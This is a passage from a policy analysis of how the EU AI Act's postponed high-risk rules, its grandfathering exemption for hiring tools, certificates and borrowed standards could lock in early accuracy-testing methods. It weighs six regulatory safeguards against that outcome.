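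By the time the committee wrote the standard, it would have years of company reports based on tiers the companies had set themselves, and few or none based on anything else. The same problem arises in Cowan's model of competing technologies. The committee could easily write these tiers into the standard simply because every company already used them.

### Hiring tools first sold before December 2027

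When the European Union postponed the high-risk rules, it also enlarged an exemption. Under Article 111(2), the AI Act applies to a high-risk system first sold before the rules start only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For hiring tools, the postponement delayed that cut-off by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Under Recital 39, the exemption depends on the date of the first sale of that "type and model". A company that lawfully sold one copy before the start date may therefore keep selling copies without additional obligations, as long as it leaves the design unchanged.

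| First sale of the hiring tool | With the original start date | With the new start date |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Exempt | Exempt |
| October 2026 | Must comply from the first sale | Exempt |
| November 2027 | Must comply from the first sale | Exempt |
| January 2028 | Must comply from the first sale | Must comply from the first sale |

Because of the postponement, every tool launched in those 16 months can stay outside the Act. An employer could buy the November 2027 tool in 2032 even though nobody had ever measured its recall. A competing tool launched two months later would need a test, a technical file and a declaration of conformity. The exemption covers "operators", which include employers who use the tool, so they are also exempt from their own duties under the high-risk rules. Discrimination law still applies to all of them.

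Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, including a city council that screens applicants with the tool. Other systems have no final deadline, so a supermarket chain can keep using an untested version indefinitely.

The exemption also discourages improvement. Suppose the maker of an exempt tool with 72% recall could retrain it to reach 80%. Retraining would cost €50,000 and the better tool would bring in €80,000, a gain of €30,000. But if the change is significant, the maker must also bring the tool into line with the whole Act. If that costs another €100,000, the improvement loses €70,000, and a sensible company would leave the tool alone. If 5,000 qualified people a year apply through it, the old version would reject 400 more of them than the better one.

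Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by what the provider foresaw in its first conformity assessment. An exempt tool never had that assessment, so a company could argue that it had always planned to retrain the tool, and an authority would have no file to check the claim against.

Tools built on a frontier model will probably lose the exemption fairly soon. Developers often replace these models, and when a supplier withdraws one, the toolmaker must switch to another, which is hard to describe as leaving the design unchanged. An older program that a company trained once on its own data could remain exempt for many years. Authorities will struggle to count exempt tools, because the duty to register in the EU database does not apply to them either.

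### Held-over comments, certificates and borrowed standards

Three other parts of the system could preserve an early method, although none has yet done so.

Under the accelerated procedure for the AI standards, if the first edition passes without a formal vote, comments made at the public enquiry wait for the next edition. CEN-CENELEC's announcement gives no date for finishing that next edition. Meanwhile, companies will train staff, buy software and write technical files around the first. If the first edition of the accuracy standard did not require a confidence interval, adding the requirement later would cost money for every company that had already published an accuracy figure without one, and those companies can send experts to the committee that writes the standard.

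A certificate can preserve a test method for up to four years. Suppose a notified body certifies a face-recognition system in November 2027 based on an error rate that the provider chose. Two months later, the Commission cites an accuracy standard with a better measure. The citation does not change the Act's requirements, so by itself it gives the notified body no reason to withdraw the certificate, which could run until November 2031.

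The Omnibus also allows the AI Act's standards to be used under other laws. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a machine that follows the standards cited under the AI Act also gets a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation. Under Recital 21, the Commission should request further standards for companies that fall under both the AI Act and a product law, based on the AI standards already cited. This saves companies duplicate tests, but a weak clause on accuracy could pass into the rules for lifts, toys and medical devices, and a committee correcting it later would have to revise several documents together.

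### Evidence against lock-in

Frontier developers have changed their tests too often for them to be locked in. Anthropic adopted the first framework and has published nine versions, though it would have been expected to be the slowest to change if sunk costs kept old tests in place. These revisions show that companies can easily abandon a test, but several loosened the rules. None let anyone else choose the threshold, so if anything is becoming fixed, it is the company's right to make that choice.

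That right is not secure, because the code is voluntary and Article 56(8) of the AI Act provides for its review, particularly as standards emerge. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent companies its first formal requests about their practices on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. That speed suggests regulators were not content with companies' own accounts.

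The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* repeats that, for high-risk systems, the presumption of conformity applies only to the extent that the standard covers the Act's requirements. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a standard's citation, and when a new edition replaces a cited standard, it can set a date on which the old one stops giving the presumption. The EU could therefore correct a poor accuracy standard without amending the Act, whereas changing the cigarette limits would require amending the directive if they depended on it alone.

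These legal exits do not reach an exempt hiring tool, however. It needs no presumption, so withdrawing one would not affect it.

### Six safeguards

The radio equipment rules offer some support for **expiry dates**, but the EU postponed the start of both those rules and the high-risk rules, so a date alone is weak protection. It works better if companies that benefit from the old arrangement lose something when it expires. When a presumption of conformity expires, companies have to prove conformity themselves and so have a reason to want a new standard, whereas they gain by delaying the replacement of an expired duty. A three-year limit on an accuracy standard cited in December 2027 would end in December 2030. If the second edition moved at the speed of EN 18286, JTC 21 would need to have it at public comment by mid-December 2029.

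**Publishing all test results** is well supported in theory, because a company gains nothing from a lucky pass if its failures are public too. The practical evidence is discouraging, since New York City relied on employers' own disclosures to find out who owed a bias audit. The EU has an advantage because makers of high-risk tools must register them in a database. The Commission could have makers record each planned test there before running it, although the Act does not currently require this. Exempt tools would again be missing.

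**Repetition by independent testers** has the best evidence, from the Gujarat trial, although repeat measurements were only one part of the package there. The Omnibus lets the AI Office do something similar for the AI systems it supervises, such as a hiring tool that a frontier developer builds on its own model. The office can order access to the system, inspect the company's premises, appoint independent experts and auditors, and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Recital 29 asks the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but a recital does not create a budget, and the EU has not yet shown that it will pay for the work. Repeat tests also need an agreed procedure, because otherwise a different result may only reflect a different test setting, such as the token limit.

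**A minimum threshold set by the authority** would work like the bank output floor, but AI lacks the standard calculation on which that floor relies. For a hiring tool, an authority could start with a minimum for the test itself, such as the number of qualified applicants it must include, so that companies couldn't pass on a handful of cases. A minimum for recall is harder to set because it determines what share of qualified people an employer may wrongly reject. The European Ombudsman observed that the AI standards involve "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones, which is a good reason for a public body to set the recall minimum rather than a committee of experts.

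**Restricted citation** is the easiest safeguard to adopt, and the Commission can use it without any new law. The Commission cited EN 18031 with restrictions, and it could likewise cite an accuracy standard but withhold the presumption of conformity from a provider that reports only plain accuracy. A face-recognition company would then have to pay a notified body to assess the restricted part, while the maker of the hiring tool would lose only its advantage in a later dispute.

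**Compulsory retesting when a standard arrives** would deal most directly with the exemption, but the AI Act does not require it. The car test is a partial precedent, because the EU extended the new procedure from new types to all new cars within a year. Lock-in theory also supports a common date, since no company then has to switch alone. The main objection is cost, which could be small if companies kept their raw results. In the earlier test of 1,000 applications, recall, precision and plain accuracy all come from the same decisions, so a maker that has saved each decision and each recruiter's label can calculate a new metric in minutes. It would have to repeat the 250 hours of reading only if the standard required different applications or a different panel. The Act already requires providers to keep technical documentation, including test logs, for ten years. The EU could extend this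 duty to exempt tools at little cost to their makers, provided they had tested the tools at all.

### Imperfect tests now or better ones later

In July 2026 the EU's legislators in effect decided to wait. According to Recital 40 of the Omnibus, companies' costs would rise too much to justify the original date, because there were no standards, specifications or guidance and many national authorities were not yet in place. This concern is reasonable, since a small company that pays recruiters to label thousands of applications for one metric may have to pay again if the standard requires a different one.

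Critics of waiting do not all want stricter rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the high-risk requirements excessive. He calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gained time, and that the demands will be just as heavy in December 2027. Those who want tests now object that a year without compulsory tests produces no test reports to learn from, and that tools sold in that year may never have to be tested. This is a serious weakness in the case for waiting, because the delay was meant to let better tests arrive before companies committed themselves, and the exemption for tools sold in that year lets their makers ignore the better tests.

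The best reply is that people can learn from tests that have no legal force and give no one a presumption of conformity, such as NIST's programme, the UK institute's experiments and companies' own trials. This answers the point about learning, but not the point about exempt tools.

A third option is for the Commission to write common specifications. In her inquiry, the European Ombudsman asked whether it would use them to replace deficient standards. The standards bodies and industry argue against it:

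- CEN and CENELEC (2025) warned that specifications written outside their system can be less transparent and less practical, and should remain exceptional.
- DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, argued that the necessary expertise sits in the standards bodies and that the Commission would end up creating a parallel structure.
- Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, from Sweden's National Board of Trade, points to unresolved copyright questions and warns that extending these specifications to more laws before the planned reform could cause fragmentation and uncertainty.

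The strongest argument against common specifications is about expertise, since the Commission reportedly lacked the staff to write them in 2025. The argument about transparency is weak because JTC 21 does not publish its agendas, minutes or membership, which the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* set out to discuss. Common specifications are also temporary by design. A short one could require a minimum sample, a confidence interval and at least two metrics, and leave the pass mark for later. That would need far less expertise than a complete accuracy standard.

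However, the legal opportunity for this is closing. Because the draft accuracy standard is out for public comment, it would be hard to argue in early 2027 that no standard was in sight. According to Uuk, the advisory forum that the Commission must consult had also held only two meetings by 16 November 2026.

The proposed reform of standardisation might make the choice less stark. According to The Brussels Times, it would clarify when the Commission can use common specifications and would let "interim outputs" support conformity. A company could then rely on a draft accuracy standard. Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal and could give such drafts an expiry date, so that companies would know from the start when they had to stop relying on them.
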